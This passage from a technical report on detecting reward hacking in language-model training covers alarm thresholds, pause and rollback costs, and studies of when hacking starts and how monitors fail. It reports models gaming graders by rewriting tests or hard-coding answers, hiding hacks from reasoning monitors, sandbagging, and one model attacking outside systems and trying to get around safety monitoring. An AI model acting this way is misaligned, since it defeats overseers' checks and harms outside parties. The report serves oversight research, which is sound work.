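Responses to an alarm that are cheaper than a pause justify lower thresholds. The next table applies the rule to five responses, using the same $2,000 cost of delay for each. The costs of responding to a healthy run are again assumptions. The rollback figure is the cost of a pause plus the cost of 30 discarded steps.

| Response | Cost if the run is healthy | Average run length | False responses across 200 runs | Probability of hacking at the threshold |
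|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a copy | $100 | 38 steps | About 5 per step | 2% |
| Sample more rollouts | $1,000 | 380 steps | One every 2 steps | 16% |
| Remove one environment | $8,000 | 3,000 steps | One every 15 steps | 60% |
| Pause | $40,000 | 15,000 steps | One every 75 steps | 88% |
| Roll back | $100,000 | 38,000 steps | One every 190 steps | 95% |

The first two rows are only rough guides. The delay formula is inaccurate when *L* is small, and saving a copy or sampling more rollouts does not stop the hacking, so waiting to do either costs less than $2,000 per step. Using a lower delay cost would raise the thresholds in both rows. But frequent false responses are reasonable when each costs much less than a step of delay. Polunchenko and colleagues describe a branch of the theory for this situation, where the detector restarts after each false alarm and many false alarms may precede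 the real change. Applying the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure repeatedly then gives the shortest average delay for a given frequency of false alarms.

Sampling more rollouts is especially useful because the lab can choose which ones to sample. Single attempts at different tasks avoid the correlation that wastes most of a normal step's information. If the model is hacking, spending $1,000, half the price of a step, on 128 such attempts gains the lab about 1.04 nats, nearly as much as three normal steps. Factories use the same idea in charts with variable sampling intervals, where the wait before the next sample depends on the latest result. *An economic evaluation of variable sampling interval Shewhart control charts for means* (1987) develops a cost model for these charts.

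Removing an environment causes little disruption if the lab can do it without stopping the run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that handles changes to code and data through "hot updates" instead of manual restarts. The lab needs separate metrics for each environment to identify the one at fault. Removing that environment fails if the model has learned a hack that works in several of them.

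Rolling back is less urgent once a run is paused, because the model is no longer learning to hack and the only loss from waiting is idle chip time. Staff can read rollouts and test older copies before they discard anything. The 95% in the table should therefore be based on evidence from this investigation as well as the chart.

### When harm grows faster than the delay

The rule assumes that the tenth step of undetected hacking costs the same as the first. Moderate departures from this assumption make little difference to how soon the lab detects hacking. Suppose the cost grows with the square of the delay, but a 26-step delay costs the same as before. *Asymptotic Optimality of Mixture Rules for Detecting Changes in General Stochastic Models* also covers costs of this kind. Its formula roughly halves the best average run length, to about 8,000 steps, but the lab would detect hacking less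 than two steps sooner.

Exponential growth is a more serious problem. It might apply if outputs from a hacking run become training data for other models, which then produce more such data. Poor (1998), in *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay*, studied a penalty that, for a delay of *d* steps, is proportional to

(βᵈ − 1)/(β − 1)

where β is the growth factor per step. With β = 1.1, each further step of delay costs 10% more than the one before, and a 50-step delay costs about 12 times as much as a 25-step delay. As β approaches one, the penalty approaches the ordinary linear cost.

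Occasional long delays then dominate the average cost, and a CUSUM does nothing special to prevent them. Poor proved that its performance can be arbitrarily worse than that of the best test. Halme and Koivunen describe the best test as a CUSUM that also adds ln β to the sum at every step. This gives a possible onset many steps ago more weight than a recent one with the same evidence, because the earlier onset would have done more damage. Beibel (2000), in *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay*, found a similar weighting in the Bayesian version of the problem.

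In the running example, a β of 1.1 adds 0.095 to the sum at each step. Healthy steps otherwise lower the sum by about 0.33 on average, so it still tends to fall when nothing is wrong. But the threshold has to rise from about 9.6 to 13 to keep the average run length at 15,000. This makes the average delay about two steps longer, but there are fewer very long delays. If harm grew by more than about 39% per step, the sum would rise even in a healthy run, and the alarm would behave more like a timer that prompts regular inspections.

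Even an immediate rollback cannot undo some harm, such as an attack on an outside system during a task. Suppose each step of hacking has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an incident, at a cost of $50 million. This adds $50,000 to the expected cost of each step, raising it to $52,000. The best average run length then falls from 15,000 steps to 580, and the delay falls from 26 steps to 17.

The lab would then pause a run when the probability of hacking reached only about 22%. The fleet would have a false pause every three steps, or about 16 per day, costing around $660,000 a day, which is about 3% of the $19 million daily cost of its chips. Most pauses would be false, but the policy would still be cheaper than waiting for stronger evidence. The threshold may even need to be lower, since the formula is less reliable when delay costs more than a false alarm. *Bayesian quickest detection problems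 for some diffusion processes* (2010) proves, for continuously observed data, that an alarm is never worthwhile while the odds of a change are below *rF*/*D*. In this example, that rules out pausing only at odds below 1 to 2,600.

Sixteen false pauses a day would conflict with any minimum the lab had set to preserve trust in the alarms. Shorter pauses could reduce the conflict. In one hour, a paused model could attempt about 512 different tasks once each, even if rollouts take as long as in normal training. If the model is hacking, these attempts would provide about 4.1 nats of evidence, as much as 11 normal steps, without training it further on its hacks. The hour and the restart would cost about $5,000. An automatic system could run this check and resume the run if the results were clean, so staff would see only the cases that remained suspicious.

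Pausing a run should not require strong evidence when the possible harm is irreversible and the pause is short. But no threshold on a chart can prevent an incident that occurs at the first hacked step. If a single action could cause serious harm, the monitor has to block it before it takes effect, and the sandbox has to contain whatever the monitor misses.

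## Experiments on how reward hacking appears during training

The calculations so far mostly assumed that hacking jumps from 1% to 5% of rollouts and stays there. Researchers have trained models on tasks with known loopholes and recorded how hacking develops. In some runs it became widespread within a few steps, while in others it increased gradually over more than a hundred. Several teams have also used such runs to test detectors, but few measured false alarms.

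### How fast hacking rises

The most detailed timings come from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a June 2026 study in which a language model judge scored answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. The researchers biased the judge by adding 0.5 to the scores of answers with a particular feature, such as praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B once with each of four biases on each of two datasets. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

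They dated the onset in each of those six runs using 12 definitions. The loosest required the feature to appear in 15% of high-scoring answers and the strictest in 30%, and each also required a minimum average bonus. The table shows the most common date for each run and the gap between the earliest and latest dates.

| Dataset and rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Earliest to latest date |
|---|---|---|
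| Health questions, reassuring tone | 68 | 11 steps |
| Health questions, set phrases | 91 | 4 steps |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 46 steps |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 | 142 steps |
| Health questions, self-praise | 460 | 6 steps |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 14 steps |

In five of the runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% (apparently percentage points) within about 100 steps of the onset. In the format run, use took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. This format was difficult for Qwen3-4B, which produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

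If hacking started at 1% of rollouts and climbed at the faster speed, 0.4 percentage points per step, a CUSUM with the fleet-wide threshold of 5,000,000 would raise an alarm after roughly 25 steps, when hacking had reached about 11%. At the format run's slower speed, the alarm would come after about 75 steps, when hacking had reached only about 6%. Both estimates assume the usual correlation of 0.3 within tasks.

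Hacking attempts can also fall before they rise. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two models rewrite their tests. The models tried this in many rollouts from the first step, but the attempts failed, and between about steps 10 and 25 they went back to solving the problems. They then found a rewrite that worked, and hacking became the dominant behavior. This happened in both models with all five random seeds. A lab that set its baseline from the first ten steps of such a run would have treated attempted hacking as normal.

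Hacking can also return after it falls. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes long runs in which a model learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, then learned to hack again more reliably. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, has no explanation for this. A chart therefore has to keep running after hacking seems to stop.

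Reward hacking may appear suddenly in only a minority of cases. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) classified hacking by agents in video games, simulated robots and similar environments. The hacking emerged gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%. These agents were not language models, so the proportions may not apply to language model training.

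### How much the onset varies

Even runs with identical settings start to hack at different times, as Wong and colleagues also noticed. Deng and colleagues measured this variation by training Qwen3-4B ten times with each of eight recipes, which differed in task order, learning rate or number of attempts per task. They used the median onset in five runs to predict the median in the other five, and were wrong by 23.5% on average. One recipe had an error of zero, probably because few or none of its runs reached 50% hacking, and the researchers recorded the final step as the onset for runs that didn't. The other seven recipes had an average error of about 27%.

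For an onset near step 100, that is 27 steps, and single runs vary more than medians of five runs. Comparing matched runs could therefore sometimes work, since two runs that find the same loophole 30 steps apart will differ during those 30 steps. But a comparison with one matched run takes about 46 steps to detect a rise to 5% hacking, so it would often be too slow.

A model that hacked more before training did not necessarily reach 50% hacking sooner. Hacking tended to start earlier when easy tasks came first or when the model made more attempts at each task, probably because it then had more chances to find the loophole. Extra attempts at the same tasks also add little information for the monitor, so a lab that wants more rollouts for monitoring has two reasons to add tasks instead.

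Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of a much smaller model. It predicted the median onset of reward hacking with an average error of 11.3%. They used it to choose four task orders that delayed onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orders. Such forecasts are less useful for setting thresholds, because under the earlier cost rule, even a tenfold change in the chance of hacking at each step shifts the best delay by only about six steps.

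In the rubric-based study, when hacking began depended on whether the rewarded feature tended to accompany good answers. Most features that did, or that were close to neutral, began to spread rapidly by step 116. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers early in training, began to spread rapidly only after step 450. The features that spread early are also harder to recognise as hacking, because at first they increase alongside real improvement.

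None of these experiments shows how often hacking begins in ordinary training, because researchers usually adjust the set-up until hacking appears. Golechha and colleagues switched to harder problems and, in some runs, encouraged more exploration. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes many versions of reinforcement learning tried on Qwen 3 models, which learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless told to look for exploits. A lab would have to replace the earlier assumption that hacking begins at 1 in 2,000 steps with an estimate from its own records.

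### Which metrics move first

Hacks can appear well before the model mentions them in its reasoning. In a later experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on coding exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits came with no such words, so a lab that counted only suspicious reasoning would have missed most of them. By checkpoint 44, this had fallen to 17% of 192 exploits. The early exploits looked accidental, as if the model had been reasoning normally and happened to write code that fooled the test.

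In some runs, the model learns to hack but its reasoning never reveals it. Golechha and colleagues found that models trained with a larger KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting version, more often hacked while their reasoning described an honest solution. They compared only a few runs and treat the link as a hypothesis.

The gap between the training reward and a stricter score has the opposite weakness, because it can rise without deliberate hacking. In EleutherAI's reinforcement learning runs, the gap grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Many apparent hacks were honest but faulty solutions that passed because the tests were too weak.

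Akter and colleagues tracked how well an AI judge's scores agreed with human ratings. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints. Their alarms came a median of three checkpoints before people could see that the answers had got worse. However, people rated answers at every checkpoint, which would be expensive across 200 runs.

The kind of failure that grows during training may start out rarer than others. In one of Deng and colleagues' environments, models could pass by satisfying only the example tests. At first, wrong solutions that happened to pass these tests were fairly common and solutions that hard-coded the expected answers were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. A single count of both would have started high and partly hidden the rise in hard-coding.

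### Finding the onset in training logs

The rubric-based study also tested detectors that used a run's logs, without the bonus, to estimate when hacking began. The simplest were monitors that read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. One version saw the model's reasoning and answers, and the other also saw the reward. Both missed the hacking in three of the six runs. In the other three, the first version's estimates were off by 18, 53 and 146 steps, and the second's by 38, 74 and 188.

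With only three examples per step, a shortcut used in 20% of answers has just a 49% chance of appearing in any of them. More examples would not have solved the whole problem, because the monitors judged each step separately, and a friendly closing phrase looks harmless until one sees that it has spread to almost every answer.

The best detector was a language-model agent that could choose which steps to read and run its own statistics. It found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents were less accurate. One mistook longer answers for hacking in a self-praise run and put the onset at step 158 instead of the reference step, 460. In live monitoring, that would have been a false alarm about 300 steps early.

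The agent had the complete log and could compare early answers with much later ones. A live monitor cannot do this, so the 20-step error also doesn't measure detection delay.

The researchers scored the detectors only on the six runs with reward hacking, not on the two without it, so they report no false-alarm rate for clean runs. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of clean steps and each flag raised an alarm, 16 independent checks would produce a false alarm in about 15% of clean runs, or 30 of the hypothetical lab's 200. The study's monitors also checked later steps for supporting evidence, which should lower this rate, but nobody has measured by how much.

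### Predicting an exploit before it appears

EleutherAI wanted to detect a growing tendency to hack while hacks were still too rare to count. Its method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, the donor, on exploits with no written reasoning.
2. Have the donor write reasoning for the same kind of problem.
3. Give the original model the first words of that reasoning, let it continue, and count the exploits.
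4. Multiply each exploit by the probability that the original model would have written those first words, divided by the probability that the donor would.

This is importance sampling. If the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the donor to begin in a certain way, an exploit that follows counts as one thousandth of an exploit. The table compares some of the estimates with rates that EleutherAI measured directly.

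| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The first estimate of the exploit rate was about 100,000 times too low. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the real rate rose. The method sampled reasoning in which the model planned to cheat, whereas most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning.

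The trend for each type of exploit was more useful. EleutherAI fitted a slope to the first few estimates and used it to predict which types would exceed a 10% rate. The slopes ranked all six types that did so above all ten cases that did not. But eight of those ten came from models trained on other data, so the test mostly separated models that had trained on exploits from models that had not. EleutherAI acknowledges this, and that it used supervised fine-tuning and has not tested the method in real reinforcement learning runs. The method also needs examples of the exploit in advance.

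A ranking has no false-alarm rate until a threshold is chosen. Even if a threshold had produced no false alarms in the ten negative cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 26%, which would mean 52 false alarms among 200 clean runs.

### Alarm rules in the Evaluator Stress Test

Akter and colleagues' Evaluator Stress Test looks for answers that score well because of their format. It rewrites each answer five times with a new format and the same content, and five times with new content and the same format. If the average loss of score is *F* for the format changes and *C* for the content changes, the test calculates

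*G* = *F* / (*F* + *C*)

and flags the answer when *G* is above 0.6. (The full formula adds a small constant to prevent division by zero.)

On 1,200 human-labelled answers, the test caught 79% of the gaming, and 74% of its flags were correct. Unlike the rubric-based study, this one reports a false positive rate, which was 6.2% of honest answers in one analysis and 5.1% in another. Stricter checks on the rewrites lowered that rate to 3.1% but also lowered the share of gaming caught to 71%. The test caught only 11–18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, whose scores do not depend on format.

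Its false positive rate of 6.2% makes it only slightly worse than the hypothetical lab's monitor. If a lab fed these flags into a CUSUM with an average run length of 5,000 steps, the CUSUM would detect a rise from 1% to 5% hacking in about 31 steps, compared with 23 for the hypothetical lab's monitor. The alarm rules in the study are much looser than a CUSUM. One flags any score above the 90th percentile of recent scores. Another raises an alarm when the drop in the judge's correlation with people exceeds its usual value by more than two standard deviations. A third intervenes when the test flags more than 10% of a batch.

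The next table applies these rules to 200 healthy runs with ten checks each. It assumes that checks are independent, that changes in the correlation follow a normal distribution and that each batch contains 50 answers. The study applies the percentile rule to single answers, but the table applies it to one score per check.

| Rule | Clean checks that raise an alarm | False alarms per round of 200 checks | Clean runs with a false alarm |
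|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 90th percentile | 10% | 20 | 65% |
| Two standard deviations | 2.3% | 5 | 21% |
| More than 10% of a batch flagged | 9% | 18 | 60% |

Across the lab's 5,000 streams, the percentile rule would give 500 false alarms at every step. A percentile of recent scores also rises as hacking spreads, so it has the same weakness as any moving baseline.

The 2.3% rate for the second rule holds only if the lab knows the usual average and standard deviation. The study's protocol estimates them from five calibration checkpoints, which raises the rate to about 7%. The protocol also allows no alarms during calibration, but the study reports alarms at checkpoints 3 and 4, so it is unclear what baseline those alarms used.

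### How many clean runs a test needs

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) also reports few false alarms, but its figures, like those of Akter and colleagues, are for single responses. Neither study measures how often a healthy run would set off an alarm over its full length.

That would take many clean runs. If a detector raises no alarm in 59 of them, a lab can be 95% confident that the detector gives a false alarm in fewer than 5% of clean runs. Supporting the average run length of 15,000 steps from the cost calculation would require about 45,000 clean steps without an alarm, or 112 runs of 400 steps.

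Deng and colleagues plan to release the data from their 325 runs, which contain 75,399 steps and a label for every rollout. The steps before hacking begins could provide enough data for a useful test of a detector's false alarms. But the runs all train small models on two planted loopholes in similar coding problems, so a lab would still need its own runs without reward hacking.

### When hacking continues

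In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they let reward hacking continue unchecked. They taught a model about several exploits, then trained it on coding environments from Claude Sonnet 3.7's training that they knew were vulnerable to hacking. Once the model had learned to hack, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters and three exploits, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests could run. The models often learned to hack, but they did not consistently misbehave in other ways. Two runs of Olmo-7B that differed only in their random seed framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of trials of one test. The team also trained models with the loopholes disabled, and the Olmo-7B version still became slightly more prone to misbehave,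 so hacking may not explain the whole increase. The team suspects that, with only three exploits, the models could memorise them without becoming more inclined to cheat in general.

Anthropic's 80-environment experiment, described earlier, used a much larger model and did not need planted loopholes. According to Anthropic, either a model had hacked each environment in a real training run or reviewers had found it hackable. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model attacked outside systems even after describing them as real, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The starting model made no unauthorised attacks. A normal run would contain a smaller share of faulty environments, since Anthropic's review in April flagged just over 10% of its production mix for problems of any kind.

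The same model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader to satisfy. When a lab tests finished models for hacking that its charts missed, it therefore needs to include tasks where cheating would earn a high score.

These experiments show little about how quickly the damage builds up. Golechha and colleagues report test results throughout training for one run, but for the others they tested a single checkpoint, chosen soon after hacking peaked. It is unclear whether ten more steps of hacking do slightly more harm or much more, and the answer affects how early a lab should pause a run. A lab could investigate this by running the same tests on checkpoints saved at regular intervals from a run in which the model hacked.

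## Experiments on how often monitors are wrong

The hypothetical lab knows that its monitor flags 5% of honest rollouts and 85% of hacking ones, and assumes that neither figure changes. Real monitors have come close to those figures on fixed test data. But some have flagged far more honest rollouts on new tasks than their thresholds were meant to allow, and some have lost more than half their sensitivity during training.

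### Accuracy on fixed data

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built a dataset called MALT to check its own monitors. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. They include 103 natural examples of reward hacking and 1,014 transcripts that reviewers confirmed were harmless.

At a 5% false positive rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. METR had to instruct models to produce most of the sandbagging examples. It chose 5% because its researchers had time to review about that many false positives during an evaluation.

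With 103 examples, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 79% to 92%. The false positive rate is uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction. An error that large is enough to make a chart of flags unreliable, as in the earlier example where the rate drifted from 5% to 6.2%.

METR found the hacks by looking for anomalous scores and suspicious keywords, with some help from automated classifiers, and then reviewed each one. Hacks that leave no such traces are probably missing from the dataset, so nobody knows how many of them the monitors would catch. The monitors also missed a few obvious hacks that METR found in other ways.

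Another 8,229 transcripts are probably harmless, but nobody has reviewed them thoroughly. METR expects about 6% of their labels to be wrong, and it left them out of its accuracy tests. A lab that treated them all as honest could badly misjudge its monitor. If every mislabelled transcript contained reward hacking, a monitor with a true false positive rate of 5% would appear to have a rate of

0.94 × 5% + 0.06 × 87% ≈ 9.9%

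The lab might then raise the threshold and lose sensitivity for no reason.

Sensitivity also depends on the hack. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes using GPT-4o to monitor one of OpenAI's frontier models during training. The model had discovered two exploits that worked in nearly every coding environment. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 80% of one and 40% of the other, or 60% overall, while one that also read the model's reasoning caught 95%. METR found that hiding the reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, but it had few hacking transcripts with visible reasoning to test.

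A monitor may also be less accurate on a model that has only begun to hack. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained a monitor on models fine-tuned either entirely on hacks or entirely on ordinary data, then tested it on models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two. For a Llama model, the monitor's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.96 when all the fine-tuning data were hacks but 0.76 when only 5% were. Two other model families showed no such drop.

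### Alarms within a single attempt

Two recent studies tested ways to turn a monitor's scores into alarms with a guaranteed error rate. Both applied them to individual attempts at a task, to stop an attempt early if it was going to fail. In a training run, these methods would be better suited to flagging rollouts, but a lab could also apply them to the run itself.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a few hundred labelled attempts in which a verifier has scored every step. It uses them to estimate how much more likely a sequence of scores is in a failed attempt than in a successful one. It then finds the highest value this ratio reached in each successful attempt and sets a threshold that few successful attempts would cross. This last step resembles replaying a chart on clean runs.

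The table shows results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of research, when the target was to stop at most 40% of successful attempts.

| Method | Successful attempts stopped | Failed attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

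The raw score exceeded the target because the method checks it again at every step. The threshold from Ville's inequality is valid only for a true e-process, and a ratio estimated from data is only approximately an e-process.

On a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator saved 16% of the tokens by stopping attempts early, but this reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%.

With the settings in the study, a 5% false-alarm limit requires at least 116 successful attempts for calibration, and a 0.1% limit requires about 10,200. An alarm on whole training runs would require the same numbers of clean runs. The replay method described earlier needs only 19 and 999 clean runs for the same limits, but its guarantee holds on average over the sets of past runs the lab might have had. E-valuator's threshold keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit for nearly every such set.

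*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the estimated ratio is necessary by comparing E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the raw score. On mathematics problems, the threshold caught about as many failures as the version of E-valuator in the table, and caught them much earlier, about halfway through the attempt. Another version of E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on one of the two models.

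The results for the simple threshold differ between studies, and it did poorly on HotpotQA. This may be partly due to the quality of the scores. Schirmer and colleagues used a model trained to check mathematical steps, while the HotpotQA scores came from a general-purpose model asked to estimate the chance of success. When they replaced their scores with a low-compute measure of the model's own confidence, the share of failures caught fell from more than 90% to about 50% at a similar false-alarm rate, a much larger difference than any choice of test made.

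### When the judge changes

A provider can update a language-model judge without telling the lab, so a shift in the share of items flagged may come from the judge or from the trained model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with a fixed set of 200 reference items that people have already scored. After every fifth item in the live stream, the current judge rescores one reference item. The reference items and their human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

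One e-process tracks this gap while another tracks the quality of the live items. If the reference alarm sounds before the live alarm, or within a set time after it, the method attributes the problem to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the problem to the system the judge is scoring.

Li simulated streams of 1,200 items from two datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. The table compares three tests for a change in the judge. The change was a real update that replaced the judge with a newer, slightly more lenient version.

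| Test | False alarms on unchanged streams (answers, summaries) | Updates detected (answers, summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% |
| Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |

The rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry default, runs a 5% significance test on recent data each time the judge scores a reference item, up to 240 times per stream. It raised an alarm before the judge had changed in 16 of 60 streams of answers and 10 of 60 streams of summaries.

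The e-process raised a false alarm in about two of the 60 unchanged streams, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, just above the 10% limit Li had set for each stream. Even at the observed rate of about 3%, a fleet of 5,000 such streams would produce about 150 false alarms. The e-process was also slow, taking about 500 items to detect the update.

A small reference set is not enough. With 50 items and one new score for every 20 live items, the e-process detected only 7% of the updates. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, the live alarm usually went off first, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 streams of answers. With 200 items and one new score for every 5 live items, it never made this error. Waiting longer before attributing the change also helped.

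The hypothetical lab would need only one reference set for each of its three monitor versions, not one for each of its 5,000 streams. People would have to rescore the items from time to time because standards change. Even then, the reference items can miss some losses of accuracy. A judge may score them exactly as before and still miss a new hack, because they don't reflect changes in the trained model's answers.

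### Thresholds that miss their targets

Wong and colleagues studied how well monitors work as a model changes. They used three environments and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Two of the environments were the coding and biography tasks described earlier. In the third, a patient asked a medical question and suggested an answer, which was wrong half the time. The model earned a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. It learned to side with patients even when they were wrong, although correct answers earned more.

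They tested a probe and a language-model judge in each environment, usually with a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate. They set the coding probe's threshold on unrelated data and the judges' thresholds on examples of the actual task. The next table shows how some of these monitors performed on the actual tasks before training. The last column applies the running example to each monitor, with an average run length of 5,000 steps and a correlation of 0.3 between attempts at the same task.

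| Monitor | Target false positive rate | Actual rate | Sensitivity | Delay in detecting a rise from 1% to 5% hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical lab's monitor | 5% | 5.0% | 85% | 23 steps |
| Coding judge | 5% | 3.5% | 67% | 26 steps |
| Coding probe | 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 163 steps |
| Coding probe | 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 126 steps |
| Coding probe | 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 237 steps |
| Medical judge | 5% | 3.2% | 14% | About 640 steps |
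| Biography judge | 5% | 25.4% | 29% | More than 20,000 steps |

The coding judge would be almost as useful as the hypothetical monitor, but the biography judge barely distinguishes hacks from honest work. It gives only whole-number scores, and even its strictest threshold flagged a quarter of the honest biographies. (The test had only 93 examples, so these rates are rough.)

The loosest threshold for the coding probe caught the most hacks but would give the slowest alarm, because false flags obscure the change. Wong and colleagues recommend loose thresholds for a different purpose, penalising or discarding hacks during training. A lab that counts flags should choose the threshold that gives the most information per rollout.

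### Sensitivity during training

In the main coding experiments, a monitor's flag reduced the reward. In most runs the models learned to hack anyway, because they found hacks that the monitors missed. In three runs trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges, not used in training, lost 30–34% of their accuracy on the same runs, so switching judges would have recovered little of the lost accuracy. In the biography task, a probe that had caught 68% of hacks in earlier tests caught only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

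Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes, by reversing a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Unlike a consistent blind spot, random errors have no pattern that a model can learn to exploit.

With random errors, the effect of a monitor depends on simple arithmetic. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, and each flag costs 3.0. The model solved about 35% of problems honestly when hacking began, so with a monitor that is 90% accurate the average rewards are

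hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Honest work pays better. At 70% accuracy, hacking would earn 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65.

Accuracy before training poorly predicted how well a real monitor would perform during training. Two of the judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, each caught 67% of hacks before training, with similar false positive rates. GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy during training, and the models trained against it solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B.

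How the lab uses a monitor also matters. Weak penalties did not prevent hacking. Stronger ones suppressed more of it but gave the model more reason to learn hacks that the monitor missed. Discarding flagged rollouts rather than penalising them preserved the probe's readings, but models still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Even discarding every rollout with a ground-truth "hack" label failed to prevent hacking in four of ten runs. The label did not cover correct solutions that also replaced the tests, or failed attempts to hack, so training kept reinforcing the habit of hacking.

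With a lower threshold, a stronger judge and easier problems, hacking in the biography task fell by 86 percentage points, although the best probe design reduced it by only 9. In the coding task, even without a monitor, only 60% of runs on easier problems learned to hack, compared with all runs on hard problems. All these results come from one small model and loopholes that the researchers understood, so the rates may differ in a large production run.

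A monitor that reads internal activations can lose sensitivity because the model writes different answers or because its activations on the same text change. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* isolates the second cause by replaying the same text through later versions of a model. The researchers built their monitor before the model had learned to hack, then froze it. On 553 labelled responses from the model after it had learned to hack, the monitor flagged every hack and had 14 false positives. Ten of the false positives contained passages about hacking, including one in which the model committed to an exploit but the response ended before any code. The labels were based only on the final answer, so the monitor may have been right to flag some of these responses.

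The researchers then trained new copies of the original model using the monitor and replayed the 553 responses at steps 360 and 720. When training directly minimised the monitor's score, known hacks had stopped setting off the original alarm by step 720. When flags only reduced the reward, the monitor still caught nearly all the known hacks. Hacking also stayed near zero in those runs, unlike in most of Wong and colleagues' runs with penalties. The studies used different models, monitors and penalties, so the reason for this difference is unclear. Because the replayed text never changed, the test could not show whether the monitor would catch new kinds of hack.

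The hypothetical lab avoids the most direct pressure by only counting flags. Its monitor could still lose sensitivity if the model discovers an unfamiliar exploit, or if a penalty enters the reward by accident, as Google found. If sensitivity fell from 85% to 30%, detecting a rise in hacking from 1% to 5% would take about 190 steps instead of 23.

A gradual loss of sensitivity could hide a rise in hacking. At 85% sensitivity, a monitor flags 13% of rollouts when a run hacks in 10% of them. At 30% sensitivity, it still flags 13% when the run hacks in 32%. Hacking could therefore triple without changing the flagged share, and the lab's correction formula would still put the hacking rate at 10%.

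### What a silent monitor means

When a monitor becomes less sensitive, a lack of alarms is weaker evidence that a run is good. Suppose 10% of the lab's 200 runs are bad, and the monitor raises an alarm at some point in 5% of good runs. The table compares a monitor that raises an alarm in 85% of bad runs with one that does so in 30%.

| | 85% of bad runs raise an alarm | 30% of bad runs raise an alarm |
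|---|---|---|
| Bad runs with an alarm | 17 | 6 |
| Good runs with an alarm | 9 | 9 |
| Bad runs with no alarm | 3 | 14 |
| Good runs with no alarm | 171 | 171 |
| Chance that a silent run is bad | 1.7% | 7.6% |

The number of alarms falls from 26 to 15, which staff could easily mistake for an improvement. If only 5% of bad runs raised an alarm, the same rate as for good runs, the monitor would provide no information, and a silent run would still have a 10% chance of being bad.

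The chance that a run is bad even though it set off no alarm also depends on how common bad runs are. If half the runs were bad, that chance would be 14% with the better alarm and 42% with the worse one. A lab therefore can't treat the lack of an alarm as equally reassuring in a well-tested environment and a new one.

### Restarting until no alarm sounds

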